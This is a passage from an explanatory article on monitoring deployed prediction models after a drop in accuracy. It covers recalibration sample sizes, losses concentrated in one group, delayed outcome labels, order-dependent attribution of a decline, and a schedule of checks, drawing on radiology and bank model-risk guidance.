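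That update also needs enough data. With 1,000 students, the updated score met the study's standard for good calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions, and with 2,000, it did so in at least 92%. In 2021, when the old score was already well calibrated, updating it with small samples mostly added random error.

### If the loss falls on one group

The 2.0 recoverable points could all come from requests about one new product. If those make up 10% of requests, the reference model is 20 points more accurate than the old model on them and no better on the rest. The company could then send these requests to people until it has a new model, and keep using the old one for everything else.

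*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, describes a similar response in a hypothetical hospital. A tool that moves urgent head scans up the queue is not approved for children, and a child with a brain haemorrhage waits several hours for a report. The hospital then keeps using the tool for adults and puts every child's head scan at the top of the queue.

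The audit has to sample the affected group separately. A random sample of 500 requests would include only about 50 for the new product, so an estimated flip rate of 6% would have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. A general update also may not help the group enough. In Davis and colleagues' pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Updating the model for everyone improved its performance in both groups but did not close the gap that had opened.

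### If labels are still arriving

Suppose staff had scored the later requests too early, when 4% of all requests needed a specialist but did not yet have that outcome on record. The recorded base rate would then be 46% instead of 50%. If the model was right about 85% of that 4%, its measured accuracy would be 2.8 points too low. Reviewers who knew the final outcomes would count the missing records as label errors, and the company might retrain its staff when it only needed to wait for the outcomes to be recorded.

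In the meantime, the team can look for changes that are detectable without outcomes. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm based on disagreement between models' predictions for new cases. This can give an early warning of harmful input shifts, but it can't detect a rise in label errors because it doesn't use the later outcomes.

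### If the order of attribution is reversed

The 3.2 points for label errors come from raising the flip rate first, while true accuracy is still 89.6%. The team could instead lower true accuracy first and raise the flip rate last. An extra wrong label does slightly less damage to a less accurate model, so the split changes:

| Part of the fall | Label errors first | Label errors last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
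| More label errors | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Recoverable by retraining | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Harder inputs or less predictable outcomes | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) discusses the same problem in banks' forecasts of credit losses. Analysts replace one input at a time and record how much the forecast moves. The movements add up to the total change in any order, but each input's share depends on the order. Averaging the shares over all orders gives the Shapley values that Zhang and colleagues use for changes in model performance.

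Averaging over the possible orders avoids an arbitrary choice between them, but it doesn't make the estimates more precise. Here the order changes the share attributed to label errors by about 0.35 points, much less than the audit's standard error of 1.0, and the company would take the same actions either way. The order would matter more if the changes in noise and accuracy were larger.

### Which checks to run, and when

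| When | Checks |
|---|---|
| Every period | Data faults, missing outcomes, base rate, true and false positive rates, calibration, scores for important groups, and any fixed reference forecaster |
| On a slower schedule, and after an alarm | A reference model trained on recent data, and a small relabelling audit |
| After an alarm | A larger audit, a split between changed inputs and changed outcomes, and a search for affected groups |

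The team should train the reference model on a schedule, because if it waits for performance to fall, it will miss some useful updates. It would have missed them in most of the insurance-claims tasks where a newer model did better. If training takes little compute, the team can run this check every period.

The Royal College of Radiologists suggests tracking simple indicators between full audits, such as the share of scans that a tool flags. In its example, disagreement between the tool and radiologists about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which prompts a review of those cases. The rise is a reasonable alarm, but the review can't measure the overall rate of label errors because it leaves out cases where the tool and the radiologist made the same mistake.

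The guidance also supports checking the data supply early. After a routine software upgrade to one site's mammography equipment, a cancer-screening tool recalled three times as many women as before, nearly half of those screened. The site fixed this by setting a new threshold for images from the upgraded equipment, without retraining the tool.

Rotalinti and colleagues recommend a different order, in which the team first checks for a fall in performance, then looks for changes in the patients or measurements, and reviews the labels last. Looking at inputs before labels makes sense when input data are easy to collect and expert reviewers are scarce. But a team should check the labels before retraining, since a new model can score better just by learning the new label errors.

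They also call dividing a decline among its causes an open challenge. For example, a sepsis model that prompts doctors to treat patients earlier can at once change the patients' condition, the tests doctors order and how both relate to the outcome. The decline in the invented case is easier to divide because the model's predictions don't affect which requests need a specialist. If staff tended to pass whatever the model flagged to a specialist, the company would need to have staff handle a random share of requests without seeing the prediction.

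American bank regulators do not prescribe the order in which to work through an alarm. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, lists adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as possible responses when a model falls short. Under the guidance, how often a bank monitors a model depends on the kind of model, its importance and the arrival of new data.

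Whatever order a team chooses, it helps to agree on it before an alarm. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes plans at Stanford Health Care that specify the metrics, the review dates, the person responsible and the action to take if a metric changes. The invented company's plan would also set the minimum acceptable accuracy and reserve some labelled requests from each period, so that reviewers could relabel the old and new ones together.
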